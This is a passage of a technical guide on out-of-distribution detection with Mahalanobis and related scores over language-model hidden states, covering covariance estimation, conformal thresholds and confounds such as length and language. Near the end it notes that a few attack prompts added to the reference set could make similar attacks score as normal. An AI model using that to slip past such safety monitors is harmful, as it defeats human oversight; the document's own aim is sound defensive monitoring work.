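Groups can also differ in density. If support questions are worded alike and creative-writing requests vary widely, a single distance cutoff will mostly flag the creative requests. The local outlier factor, which did well in Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation with few points, corrects for these differences in density.

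Neighbor scores have to keep the reference vectors, unlike a cosine score with one mean. At d = 4,096 and with 32-bit numbers, the costs per layer are:

| Score | Memory | Multiplications per new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to one mean | 16 KB | about 4,000 |
| Neighbors, 1,000 reference prompts | 16 MB | 4 million |
| Neighbors, 100,000 reference prompts | 1.6 GB | 410 million |
| Mahalanobis with a full precision matrix | 67 MB | 17 million |

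A neighbor search takes less computation than the full Mahalanobis score when n is below d, which is also when the covariance is singular. For large reference sets, approximate search can reduce the computation, though the developer still has to store the vectors or a compressed copy.

### Distances in high dimensions

In high dimensions, the distances from a prompt to its nearest and farthest neighbors can be almost equal. The difference between two independent Gaussian prompts has covariance 2Σ, so their squared distance has mean 2 tr(Σ) and variance 8 tr(Σ²). The standard deviation as a share of the mean is

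√(8 tr(Σ²)) / (2 tr(Σ)) = √(2/q),

where q = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) measures how evenly the variance is spread, as it did for the Ledoit–Wolf weight:

| Spread of variance q | Relative variation in squared distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 500 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 2% |

If all 4,096 directions have the same variance, the nearest of 1,000 reference prompts is only about 3% closer than the average one, so the identity of the nearest prompt carries very little information. The nearest-neighbor score can still detect OOD prompts, because a shift away from the reference set increases all the distances together, but it behaves much like the distance to the mean.

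For hidden states, q is usually much smaller than d, so their distances vary more. But the variation comes mainly from the few components with the most variance, so those components determine which prompts are neighbors. If they encode length or format, a prompt's nearest neighbors will be prompts of similar length or format.

The number of dimensions that prompts fill locally may also differ between kinds of text. *GeoOD*, a PyPI package that combines Mahalanobis distance with an estimate of this number, reports about 4 dimensions for code prompts and 34 for mathematics problems in a model trained on mathematics. These are the developer's own figures from a single comparison. If the difference holds more generally, neighbor distances for code and mathematics would be distributed quite differently, and anyone using them would need to check each kind of text separately.

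### Data depth

Data depth also avoids inverting a matrix. It measures how central a prompt is by counting the reference prompts on either side of it. The classical version, halfspace depth, is the share of reference prompts at least as far out as h in the direction where h is most extreme. It fails when n is at most d and the prompts are in general position, because every new prompt then lies beyond all the reference prompts in some direction and has a depth of zero.

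Averaging over directions avoids this. For a random unit vector u, let F_u(h) be the share of reference prompts whose projection onto u is no larger than that of h. The averaged depth is

D(h) = average over u of min(F_u(h), 1 − F_u(h)).

A prompt near the center has a depth close to 0.5, and one far outside has a depth close to 0. Each reference prompt counts once in each direction, no matter how far out it lies, so a few outliers have little influence.

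But a random direction mixes all the principal components. If the data are Gaussian and the variance is spread over many components, the familiar prompts have nearly the same variance, tr(Σ)/d, along almost every random direction. Averaging over directions then gives

D(h) ≈ (1/π) arctan(√(tr Σ)/‖h − μ‖).

Averaged depth decreases steadily as ‖h − μ‖ grows, so it ranks prompts almost exactly as Euclidean distance from the mean does. A typical familiar prompt has a depth of about 0.25, and a prompt twice as far from the mean has a depth of 0.15. Depth therefore loses the same information about small-variance directions as the cosine and neighbor scores, and an extreme dimension dominates its projections too.

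The average also needs many directions to be accurate. With 1,000 directions, its standard error for an ordinary prompt is about 0.005, while moving the prompt 10% farther from the mean lowers its depth by only 0.015. Whitening the hidden states first would make depth sensitive to small variances, but the developer would then have to estimate the covariance.

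## Comparing estimators by detection accuracy

Talur and colleagues tested whether a better covariance estimate improves detection. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (d = 768) to classify chatbot requests, using five or ten examples of each intent, and fitted the nearest-class Mahalanobis score to the same examples. They varied only the covariance estimator, comparing the sample covariance (with a pseudo-inverse when the matrix is singular), the diagonal, shrinkage toward λ̄I with α fixed at 0.1, and shrinkage with the Ledoit–Wolf weight. They ran each test 20 times, drawing new training examples each time.

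### Four estimators on the same utterances

The table gives average AUROCs, ordered by the size of the reference set. ROSTD-coarse merges the 12 intents in the ROSTD dataset into three. For SNIPS, Talur and colleagues picked five of the seven intents at random as familiar and used the other two as OOD.

| Dataset | Reference utterances | n/d | Plain | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
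|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse | 15 | 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.03 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD-coarse | 30 | 0.04 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| SNIPS | 50 | 0.07 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.08 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| ROSTD | 120 | 0.16 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.98 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
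| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 1.95 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.960 |

Replacing the pseudo-inverse matters far more than the choice of replacement. With 15 utterances, all three alternatives raise the AUROC from 0.714 to about 0.95. At a threshold that catches 95% of OOD requests, shrinkage flags 16% of familiar requests, compared with 66% for the pseudo-inverse. The three alternatives never differ by more than 0.006 in AUROC.

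The advantage disappears by 1,500 utterances, or about 2d, where the plain score and fixed shrinkage differ by 0.0002. The diagonal estimator scores 0.003 lower. If the published spreads are standard deviations over the 20 draws, that gap is about four standard errors, so ignoring correlations probably lowers accuracy slightly once there is enough data to estimate them.

The earlier formula for Gaussian data implies that sampling error at 2d still removes about 30% of the separation between familiar and OOD prompts. The tie shows only that shrinkage didn't recover this separation, so it isn't evidence that the covariance is accurate.

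The result at 750 utterances is more surprising because the pseudo-inverse is only 0.005 behind shrinkage, though it should do worst when n is close to d. A numerical cutoff may have removed the smallest variances, which would otherwise produce huge weights, but the paper doesn't report one. The pseudo-inverse could do much worse in other software at the same sample size.

The larger reference sets also have more intents, so the table can't fully separate the effect of sample size from that of the number of intents. Talur and colleagues also varied the number of CLINC150 intents, with ten examples of each, so sample size again grew with the number of intents. Shrinkage had a large advantage with few intents and almost none with many.

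They also compared the Mahalanobis scores with three scores taken from the classifier itself, including its highest class probability. In all six tests with 120 utterances or fewer, the plain Mahalanobis score did worse than the highest class probability, which requires no covariance estimate. With shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score did better than all three classifier scores in seven of the eight tests, but it never beat the best of them by more than about 0.015. The classifier scores aren't available for a chat model without an intent classifier.

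### Why the alternatives perform alike

The weights explain much of the agreement. Fifteen utterances give a covariance of rank 14 at most, which leaves 754 of the 768 directions in the null space. The 14 remaining directions contain all the variance, so they average 768/14, or about 55 times λ̄. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 then gives these weights:

- In the null space, 1/(0.1λ̄) = 10/λ̄.
- Along a component with the average variance of the 14, 1/(0.9 · 55λ̄ + 0.1λ̄) ≈ 0.02/λ̄.

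A null-space direction gets about 500 times the weight of a typical direction among the 14 in which the reference set varies. A request's score is therefore roughly its squared distance from the span of the reference utterances, unless its deviation lies almost entirely within those 14 directions. Raising α to 0.3 lowers the ratio to about 130, which hardly changes the ranking, so fixed shrinkage and Ledoit–Wolf can rank requests similarly even with quite different values of α. For 200 prompts at d = 4,096 and α = 0.1, the ratio is nearly 190.

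The pseudo-inverse instead scores only the 14 directions and ignores the other 754. The large gaps at the top of the table are therefore mostly due to whether a score ignores the null space. Adding a tiny ridge, as LM-Polygraph does, would probably have given a result close to shrinkage on the smallest reference sets, because the ridge score also depends mostly on distance from the span.

Talur and colleagues did not test Euclidean distance, which is shrinkage with α = 1. It also uses every direction, so it might have matched the other three. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether any information about the covariance helped when there were only 15 to 60 utterances.

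### More utterances for the same model

In a second experiment, Talur and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on five examples of each ROSTD intent, then estimated the plain covariance from different numbers of training utterances. The AUROC rose from 0.850 with 60 utterances to 0.989 with about 30,000, close to the 0.998 that Podolskiy and colleagues had reported for a model fine-tuned on the full dataset. When the detector caught 95% of OOD requests, the share of familiar requests it also flagged fell from 38% to 4%.

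Talur and colleagues plot AUROC for up to 2,000 utterances and describe a sharp rise up to 400, with only modest gains after that. They attribute the poor few-shot results to a singular covariance matrix, but a matrix estimated from 400 utterances has rank at most 399, so it is still singular at d = 768. The number of directions the matrix covers therefore seems to matter more than whether it has an inverse.

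Extra data also improved detection more than a better estimator did. On ROSTD with 60 utterances, shrinkage raised the AUROC to 0.944, closing about two thirds of the gap between the plain score and the 30,000-utterance result. The extra utterances might not need labels, because the published covariance formula subtracts the overall mean instead of each intent's mean. However, differences between intents then count as ordinary variation, so the directions that separate the intents get smaller weights than in the standard nearest-class score.

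Sample size may not account for the whole improvement. In the estimator comparison, the reference utterances were the fine-tuning examples. Training for 45 epochs on five examples of an intent is likely to pull their hidden states unusually close together, so their covariance would understate how much new requests vary. Nearly all of the 30,000 utterances were new to the model. If the 60-utterance covariance used the fine-tuning examples, the experiment changed both the number of utterances and whether the model had trained on them. The paper also doesn't specify which utterances supplied the class means.

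### What carries over to a large language model

The failure of the pseudo-inverse with very few prompts should carry over, because it follows from the rank of the matrix. The sample sizes at which the plain score recovers are much less certain to do so. If the required sample size scales with dimension, 400 utterances at d = 768 would correspond to about 2,100 prompts at d = 4,096, and a sample size of 2d would be 8,192 prompts. But fine-tuning on 12 intents may have concentrated most of the variance in the 11 or so directions that separate them. A few hundred utterances would then have been enough because there were only 12 intents, and scaling by d would be wrong.

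A general chat model usually lacks the intent labels and the fine-tuning, so its hidden states may have many directions of moderate variance. Its prompts also vary much more in length and format than one-sentence requests to an assistant. These differences could make the covariance harder to estimate, or make a well-estimated covariance less useful.

### Larger models with a fixed ridge

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests models without fine-tuning or class labels. It reports 59 pairings of models and detection tasks, 51 on images and eight on text. The text models are BERT and three sizes of Qwen3, the largest of which has 2,560 dimensions.

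They compared two detectors on the same averaged hidden states. The first is a one-mean Mahalanobis score. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion network on familiar hidden states to learn how their density changes from place to place. At a new hidden state, it compares the squared slope of the log density with its curvature, and it flags values that are unusual for familiar prompts. The AUROCs on text were:

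| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations get stronger. ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis score converge on Qwen3-4B. But on the SST film reviews, the gap closed because ReSCOPED caught up, while the Mahalanobis score did best on BERT, the weakest model. The text results have no error bars, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

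The gap between the detectors also narrowed in a harder image test, with 200 ImageNet classes as familiar data and two near-OOD sets. It averaged 0.093 on the smallest version of the vision model DINOv3 and 0.005 on the largest. The Mahalanobis score's detection accuracy rose from 0.707 to 0.887, still below the maximum, so a ceiling effect alone does not explain the smaller gap.

This convergence provides little evidence about covariance estimators because Barkley and colleagues used only one, the sample covariance with a ridge of 10⁻⁴. If the average variance is 0.25, that ridge is equivalent to shrinkage with α = 0.0004, which is almost none.

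CLINC150 also provided plenty of data. Its 15,000 familiar training utterances are almost six times the hidden dimension of Qwen3-4B. Under the Gaussian formula, that is enough to keep about 91% of the separation that a known covariance would give. With only 1,000 utterances, the sample covariance would have been singular, and the two detectors might not have agreed.

Stronger representations also didn't make up for the missing labels. Talur and colleagues reached 0.961 on CLINC150 by fine-tuning a much smaller encoder on ten examples per intent, compared with 0.903 for Qwen3-4B. The two experiments may use different test splits, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a few labels can improve detection more than a bigger model can.

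### Mahalanobis scores and hallucinated answers

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty measures, including three versions of the Mahalanobis score, on Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. These models have larger hidden states, with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions. For the Mahalanobis scores, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the response tokens and fitted the detector to 1,000 training examples per task. One version was the relative score, with C4 as its background, and another was robust density estimation.

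The four tasks were answering from supplied documents (RAGTruth), answering short factual questions (PreciseWikiQA), writing long factual answers (LongWiki), and declining questions about invented things (NonExistentRefusal). The table gives the AUROC for separating bad responses from good ones, averaged over the three models. The error shares are ranges across the models.

| Task | Responses with errors | Plain | Relative | Robust | Response length |
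|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 57% to 67% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 86% to 93% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| LongWiki | 74% to 89% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 83% to 96% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated responses need not be atypical, because the model generates them in the same way as correct ones. That would explain an AUROC of 0.5, but the observed 0.27 means bad responses usually scored as more typical than good ones.

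Two features of the setup could have reversed the ranking. First, most of the responses contained errors. If the training responses were similar and unfiltered, the reference set consisted mainly of bad answers, and good answers could have scored as outliers. Vazhentsev and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting only to good answers. Second, response length could have contributed, because an average over more tokens varies less and tends to lie closer to the mean. On RAGTruth, longer responses contained errors more often. For Llama 2 13B, the error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest.

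The covariance was also badly underdetermined, because it was estimated from 1,000 training responses, about one for every four or five dimensions. Agnimo and colleagues specify no ridge or shrinkage and used LM-Polygraph's defaults. If their version of LM-Polygraph searches for a ridge, as the documented code does, the plain Mahalanobis score mostly measured distance from the span of the training responses.

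Another of their results supports this reading. They tested a hybrid measure that averages two percentile ranks, one for the response's perplexity (how improbable its words are under the model) and one for its Mahalanobis score. Each rank is the share of training responses with a lower or equal value. The hybrid's average AUROCs on the four tasks were 0.44, 0.64, 0.57 and 0.43, the same as for perplexity alone. On RAGTruth, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.27, so it should have lowered the hybrid's AUROC if it had contributed anything.

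This is probably because nearly every new response scored higher than all the training responses. Those responses would all have a Mahalanobis percentile of 100%, whatever their content, so perplexity alone would determine their ranking. A tiny ridge on a singular covariance produces this pattern, because only new responses have a component in the null space.

The results therefore don't show which of the three versions best detects unfamiliar prompts. The robust score had the highest AUROC of the three on every task, but it was still at or below chance, and the tasks tested whether the scores could find errors, not unfamiliar prompts. None of these three studies compares covariance estimators on the same hidden states at d = 4,096 or above, so a developer at that size has to run the comparison.

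### Running a comparison

The aim is to change only the estimator. A developer can extract and store the hidden states once, then do everything below on the stored vectors.

1. Fix the model, layer, token position and scaling. Split the familiar prompts into a pool for reference sets and a test set, with no duplicates or close paraphrases across the split. If the model was fine-tuned, use only prompts that it did not train on.

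2. Choose the estimators and write down how each one inverts the matrix. "Mahalanobis" can mean a pseudo-inverse in Fortuna, a searched ridge in LM-Polygraph, and a ridge of 10⁻⁴ in the work of Barkley and colleagues. Include Euclidean distance, to find out whether the covariance helps at all. Also include the prompt's length as a score by itself, as Agnimo and colleagues did with response length. If length alone separates the test sets, a detector can look good without responding to content.

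3. Sweep the size of the reference set. At d = 4,096, sizes of 200, 1,000, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 cover values of n/d from about 0.05 to 4, including the risky region around 1. A developer with only 2,000 prompts can go up to about 1,000 and check whether accuracy is still rising.

4. Draw about 20 reference sets at each size, and give every estimator the same draws. The pool should be several times larger than the largest reference set. Otherwise the draws share most of their prompts, and the results look more stable than they are.

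5. Report near and far OOD prompts separately. Far OOD prompts may be easy for every estimator, as they were with the untuned LLaMA models, so an average over all test sets would hide most of the differences.

6. Compare estimators by their difference on each draw. A lucky reference set tends to help all of them, and subtracting removes that shared variation.

The benefit of pairing can be large. Suppose two estimators each have a standard deviation of 0.03 across draws, about what Talur and colleagues found on ROSTD-coarse with shrinkage, and their results have a correlation of 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference is then

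0.03 · √(2(1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.0095.

When the estimators share the same 20 draws, the average difference between them has a standard error of 0.002, compared with 0.0095 if each had its own draws. An advantage of 0.005 would be more than two standard errors in the paired comparison, but only about half of one in the unpaired comparison.

Repeated reference draws don't account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.95 measured on 200 familiar and 200 OOD prompts has a standard error of about 0.011. To account for this uncertainty, Agnimo and colleagues resampled the test responses 1,000 times, using the same resample for both measures, and computed a 95% interval for the difference. A developer can do the same within each reference draw, resampling the familiar and OOD prompts separately.

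The shrinkage weight α and the number of components k should be chosen without using the test OOD prompts. Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 for every dataset. The values can also be chosen by held-out likelihood, or by tuning on one kind of OOD prompt and testing on others, for example choosing α with translated prompts and testing on new intents. Barkley and colleagues similarly set ReSCOPED's noise level on one pair of image datasets and kept it for all their tests, including those on text. The accuracy at the best value found on the test data is still worth reporting, but only as an upper limit on what tuning could achieve. Each estimator should get a similar amount of tuning, since searching over 50 values of k gives truncation more chances of a good result by chance than shrinkage gets from a single fixed α.

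The most accurate estimator for one use of a model may not be the most accurate for another. When Agnimo and colleagues ranked uncertainty measures for the same model on different datasets, the rankings hardly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. Rankings for different models on the same dataset agreed better, at 0.30 to 0.71. These figures cover many kinds of uncertainty measure, so rankings of covariance estimators may be more consistent. Still, they suggest that a developer should rerun the comparison when the familiar prompts change, even if the model stays the same.

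## Setting the threshold and checking false alarms

Once a comparison has settled the estimator, the developer still has to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms at an acceptable rate.

### Why the chi-squared cutoff fails

If familiar hidden states are Gaussian and μ and Σ are exact, the Mahalanobis score has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. At d = 4,096, only 1% of familiar prompts would score above about 4,310. This cutoff is convenient because it needs no extra data, but it can be badly wrong in either direction:

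- **Sampling error** raises the scores of new prompts. With 40,960 reference prompts, new familiar prompts average 4,551 with a standard deviation of about 106, so the cutoff would flag almost 99% of them.
- **Shrinkage** lowers the scores. Suppose 96 components have a variance of 42.25 and the other 4,000 have a variance of 0.01, so the average variance is 1. With α = 0.1, each small component adds about 0.09 to the average score instead of 1. Even without sampling error, familiar prompts would average about 470, and an OOD prompt would need nine times that score to be caught.
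- **Truncation** reduces the degrees of freedom to k. For k = 100 the cutoff is 136. If the directions were fixed in advance and the reference set had 1,000 prompts, this cutoff would flag about 8% of familiar prompts. But components chosen for their large sample variance usually have overestimated variances, which lowers the scores again.
- **A poor fit** spreads the scores out. If the overall size of familiar deviations varies by an extra 10% from prompt to prompt, the standard deviation of the score rises from 91 to about 820, and the cutoff flags about 40% of familiar prompts.

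Real features often fit a Gaussian poorly, as the uneven feature lengths in Müller and Hein's image models showed. Feng and colleagues mention typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 for their guard models. If the features were Gaussian with the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, nearly all familiar inputs would have distances between 58 and 62. The wider range is only weak evidence of a poor fit, because it may cover several models and some unfamiliar conversations.

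Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the fitting prompts' scores avoids the Gaussian assumption, but new prompts of the same kind score higher than the fitting prompts, so the detector flags more than the intended 1% of them. Shrinkage reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it.

### A held-out calibration set

Conformal calibration solves both problems by taking the threshold from familiar prompts that played no part in the fit:

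1. Set aside m familiar prompts at random, keeping duplicates and close paraphrases on the same side of the split.
2. Fit the mean and covariance to the remaining n prompts. Choose α or k using only those prompts too.
3. Score the m calibration prompts and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a target false alarm rate a, use the score at rank ⌈(m + 1)(1 − a)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With m = 500 and a = 0.05, (m + 1)(1 − a) is 475.95, so the threshold is the 476th smallest score.
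5. Flag a new prompt if its score is above the threshold.

If a new familiar prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 476th calibration score in 25 of those places, so the false alarm rate is 25/501, or 4.99%. This rate is the same for any covariance estimator, and for cosine and neighbor scores. A poor estimator instead makes the detector miss more OOD prompts.

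A 1% false-alarm target requires at least 99 calibration prompts. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of prompts, so no finite threshold gives the guarantee.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that unwanted prompts in the calibration set usually make the detector flag too few prompts. At m = 500 and a 1% target, the threshold is the 496th smallest score, which is the fifth highest. Five very strange prompts could therefore set the threshold so high that the detector hardly flags anything. The developer should read the highest-scoring calibration prompts but remove only those that don't belong, because deleting familiar prompts for scoring high would bring back the false alarms.

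### How far the rate can miss 1%

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the false alarm rate for one calibration set can be higher. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), this rate follows a Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (m + 1)a rounded down. For m = 500 and a = 0.01, this is Beta(5, 496), which has a mean of 1.00% and a standard deviation of 0.44%.

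| Calibration prompts m | Range of the true false alarm rate in 90% of draws |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 2.9% |
| 500 | 0.39% to 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.66% to 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.84% to 1.2% |

The relative error in the false alarm rate is about 1/√(ma), or 45% at m = 500. This error doesn't average out in use, because every new prompt is compared with the same threshold. If the rate is 1.8%, a service with 100,000 familiar prompts a day gets about 1,800 false alarms daily until someone recalibrates the threshold.

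A developer who needs to keep the false alarm rate at or below 1% can set the threshold at a higher-ranked score. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cutoff that keeps the false alarm rate below the target with a chosen probability. At m = 500, using the usual 496th score leaves a 44% chance that the true rate is above 1%. Using the 499th score reduces that chance to 4%, but it lowers the average false alarm rate to 0.4%, so the detector catches fewer OOD prompts.

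### Dividing the prompts

Each prompt used for calibration is one fewer for the covariance. The cost depends on how many variances the detector estimates. Take 2,000 familiar prompts and a detector with k = 100 whitened components. The earlier approximation √(1 − k/n) gives the share of the separation between familiar and OOD prompts that survives sampling error:

| Prompts for the covariance | Prompts for the threshold | Separation kept | False alarm rate, 90% range |
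|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 100 | 97% | 0.05% to 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 97% | 0.39% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 0.54% to 1.6% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 89% | 0.62% to 1.5% |

Using 500 calibration prompts instead of 100 reduces separation by less than one percentage point and makes the false alarm rate much more predictable. Beyond 1,000, the threshold improves slowly and the covariance estimate gets worse faster. It therefore seems sensible here to use 500 to 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts for calibration and the rest to estimate the covariance.

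Estimating a full covariance at d = 4,096 takes many prompts, so setting aside too many for calibration reduces the separation. With 10,000 prompts in total, using 500 for calibration keeps 75% of the separation, while using 5,000 keeps only 43%.

Refitting the covariance on all the prompts after calibration changes the scale of the scores, so keeping the old threshold breaks the guarantee on the false alarm rate.

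### Leave-one-out scoring

With only 200 prompts, any split leaves too few on one side. Leave-one-out scoring uses every prompt for both purposes by scoring each one with a detector fitted to the others. Refitting 200 times at d = 4,096 would take 200 matrix factorizations, but a rank-one update gives the same scores from a single fit:

1. Compute the mean μ̂ and the deviations xⱼ from all n prompts. Form B = Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ + κI, with the same κ = (n − 1)αλ̄/(1 − α) as in the n by n method for shrinkage. The score (h − μ̂)ᵀB⁻¹(h − μ̂) ranks prompts exactly as the shrunk Mahalanobis score does.
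2. Compute each prompt's fitted score, sⱼ = xⱼᵀB⁻¹xⱼ.
3. Convert it to the leave-one-out score, (n/(n − 1))² · sⱼ / (1 − nsⱼ/(n − 1)).
4. Use the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ as the threshold for new prompts, scored with B and μ̂.

The conversion works because removing prompt j lengthens its deviation from xⱼ to nxⱼ/(n − 1) and subtracts (n/(n − 1))xⱼxⱼᵀ from B. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of B after this subtraction. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) describes using the formula to add observations one at a time. *Fast, Sample-Efficient, Affine-Invariant Private Mean and Covariance Estimation for Subgaussian Distributions* (2023) uses rank-one updates to remove outliers without inverting the matrix again.

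The correction can be large. With n = 200, it raises fitted scores of 0.90 and 0.95 to leave-one-out scores of 9.5 and 21.2. If n is at most d and there is no ridge, the denominator is zero because the removed prompt lies outside the span of the others.

The formula holds κ fixed, and removing one of 200 prompts would hardly change κ. Other steps that learn from the prompts, such as standardizing coordinates or choosing principal components, have to be repeated without prompt j. Min and colleagues did not do this for their backdoor detector. Leave-one-out scoring can't help if the model was fine-tuned on the reference prompts.

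Leave-one-out thresholds lack the exact guarantee that a separate calibration set gives, because each score comes from a slightly different detector. They are least reliable when removing one prompt changes the fit a lot, which happens with little shrinkage and n near d. At n = 200, a 1% threshold is only the second-highest score, so a 5% target, which uses the tenth-highest, is more realistic.

### What 20 Swahili conversations changed

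A correct threshold controls false alarms only on prompts like those in the calibration set. In their 2026 benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), Feng and colleagues tested a harmless change of language by machine-translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They scored the translations with a weighted sum of a guard model's score and a Mahalanobis distance. Their threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

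The combined detector flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, although the guard model alone flagged none. After Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, the combined detector's rate fell to 7.6%, which was still more than seven times the rate on familiar conversations.

The detector used one mean and one covariance, fitted to the last token's hidden state in the final layer of a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B. Neither the paper nor the documentation of its software package, *MOOD Bench*, explains how the code inverts the covariance or mentions shrinkage, a ridge or truncation. The training set had 85,164 safe and unsafe conversations, so the safe ones probably far outnumbered the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions.

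Twenty conversations can have this effect because they all differ from the reference set in the same way. Suppose r new prompts join n old ones, and the average of the new group lies at a squared Mahalanobis distance D² from the old mean. The mean moves only r/(n + r) of the way toward them. The matrix of summed squares and products changes in at most r directions, including the one that separates the two languages. Variance along that direction rises, so its weight falls. The new group's average ends up at a squared distance of at most

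nD²/(n + r + rD²),

which is below n/r however large D² was. With n = 1,000 and r = 20, a distance of 100 falls to about 7, while the mean moves only 2% of the way. With n = 40,000, it falls to about 41 and the mean hardly moves. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from the covariance.

This calculation doesn't fully explain the MOOD result. If about half of the training conversations were safe, n/r would be about 2,100. For Gaussian data in 3,584 dimensions, a score 2,100 above average would be 25 standard deviations above the mean, and the detector would still flag it. Scores on familiar inputs may have varied much more than they would for Gaussian data, the fit may have used fewer conversations, or the guard model's score may have brought the total below the threshold.

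The experiment covers one language, one model and apparently one choice of 20 examples. Translation probably moves most prompts in a similar direction, but a mixture of ten new languages, or of rare tasks that each differ in their own way, might need many more examples. The Swahili conversations were also translations of familiar ones, so Swahili speakers' conversations on other topics could still score high.

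The Swahili test set contained only safe prompts, so it can't show whether the detector would catch an unsafe conversation in Swahili. The added examples lower the weight of the language direction for every prompt, safe or not. Because the covariance is so sensitive to added examples, contamination of the reference set is also dangerous. The online-estimation paper warns that outliers can significantly distort the sample covariance, and 20 attack prompts in the reference set could make similar attacks score as normal.

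### Length, template and language

Language is one of several surface features that can be mistaken for unfamiliarity. A developer can test each feature by changing it while keeping the content the same, or by comparing prompts that already share it.

**Length.** Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, sorted familiar and OOD texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of each from every bin. The tests used Qwen3-0.6B. One score measured the spread and drift of hidden states. The other was a Mahalanobis distance over nine features that summarize how the model's internal activations change across layers, with a ridge of 0.001. The AUROCs before and after matching were:

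| OOD texts | Spread and drift, before | After | Mahalanobis, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Toxic chats | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Matching inputs by length removed nearly all of the spread and drift score's apparent accuracy on spam and jailbreaks. The Mahalanobis score stayed accurate, but matching kept only 30% of the spam test inputs, so its result applies only to the lengths that both groups share. A detector that uses full hidden states could depend on length more than a detector that uses nine summary features.

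The Mahalanobis score ranked toxic chats and hate speech as more familiar than ordinary text, even after matching. The average of these toxic and hateful texts was farther from the reference mean, but the texts were more tightly clustered, so many had smaller distances. A detector can therefore miss the prompts it is meant to catch even if it passes the length test.

The developer can compute the false alarm rate separately for short, medium and long familiar prompts. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, 500 prompts give only about five false alarms, which is too few to compare across groups, so a temporary threshold set for 10% is more informative. If short prompts cause most of the alarms, the developer can set a separate threshold for each length group, using at least 99 calibration prompts per group for a 1% target.

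Scoring the same familiar prompts under two chat templates or system prompts tests whether the detector responds to formatting. An AUROC well above 0.5 between the two versions means it does. In that case, any comparison between familiar and OOD prompts should use the same template for both groups, because a difference in template could otherwise account for the apparent detection. This matters most for last-token hidden states, because the template often determines the last token.

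**Language.** Translate both familiar and OOD prompts, then score all four groups:

| | Reference language | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content | should pass | should pass if the service supports the language |
| Unfamiliar content | should score high | should score higher than familiar content in the same language |

If both groups in the other language score equally high, the detector is responding to language and can't distinguish content in that language. Translating familiar prompts into the other language and back is a useful control. If the back-translated prompts also score high, translation has changed the wording enough to cause false alarms by itself.

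### When to refit

A new model version or further fine-tuning can change the meaning of every direction in the hidden state, so the developer should extract hidden states from the reference prompts again and refit the mean, covariance and threshold. The developer should do the same after switching to a different layer or token position. Lowering the numerical precision may have a smaller effect, but the developer should still test it.

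For a new system prompt or template, the developer can first score 500 familiar prompts that were not used for the fit or the threshold. At a 1% target, about five should trigger an alarm. If the threshold also came from 500 prompts, random variation in the two samples would produce ten or more alarms about 9% of the time, even if nothing had changed. Fifteen or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so that count would be a reasonable trigger for refitting.

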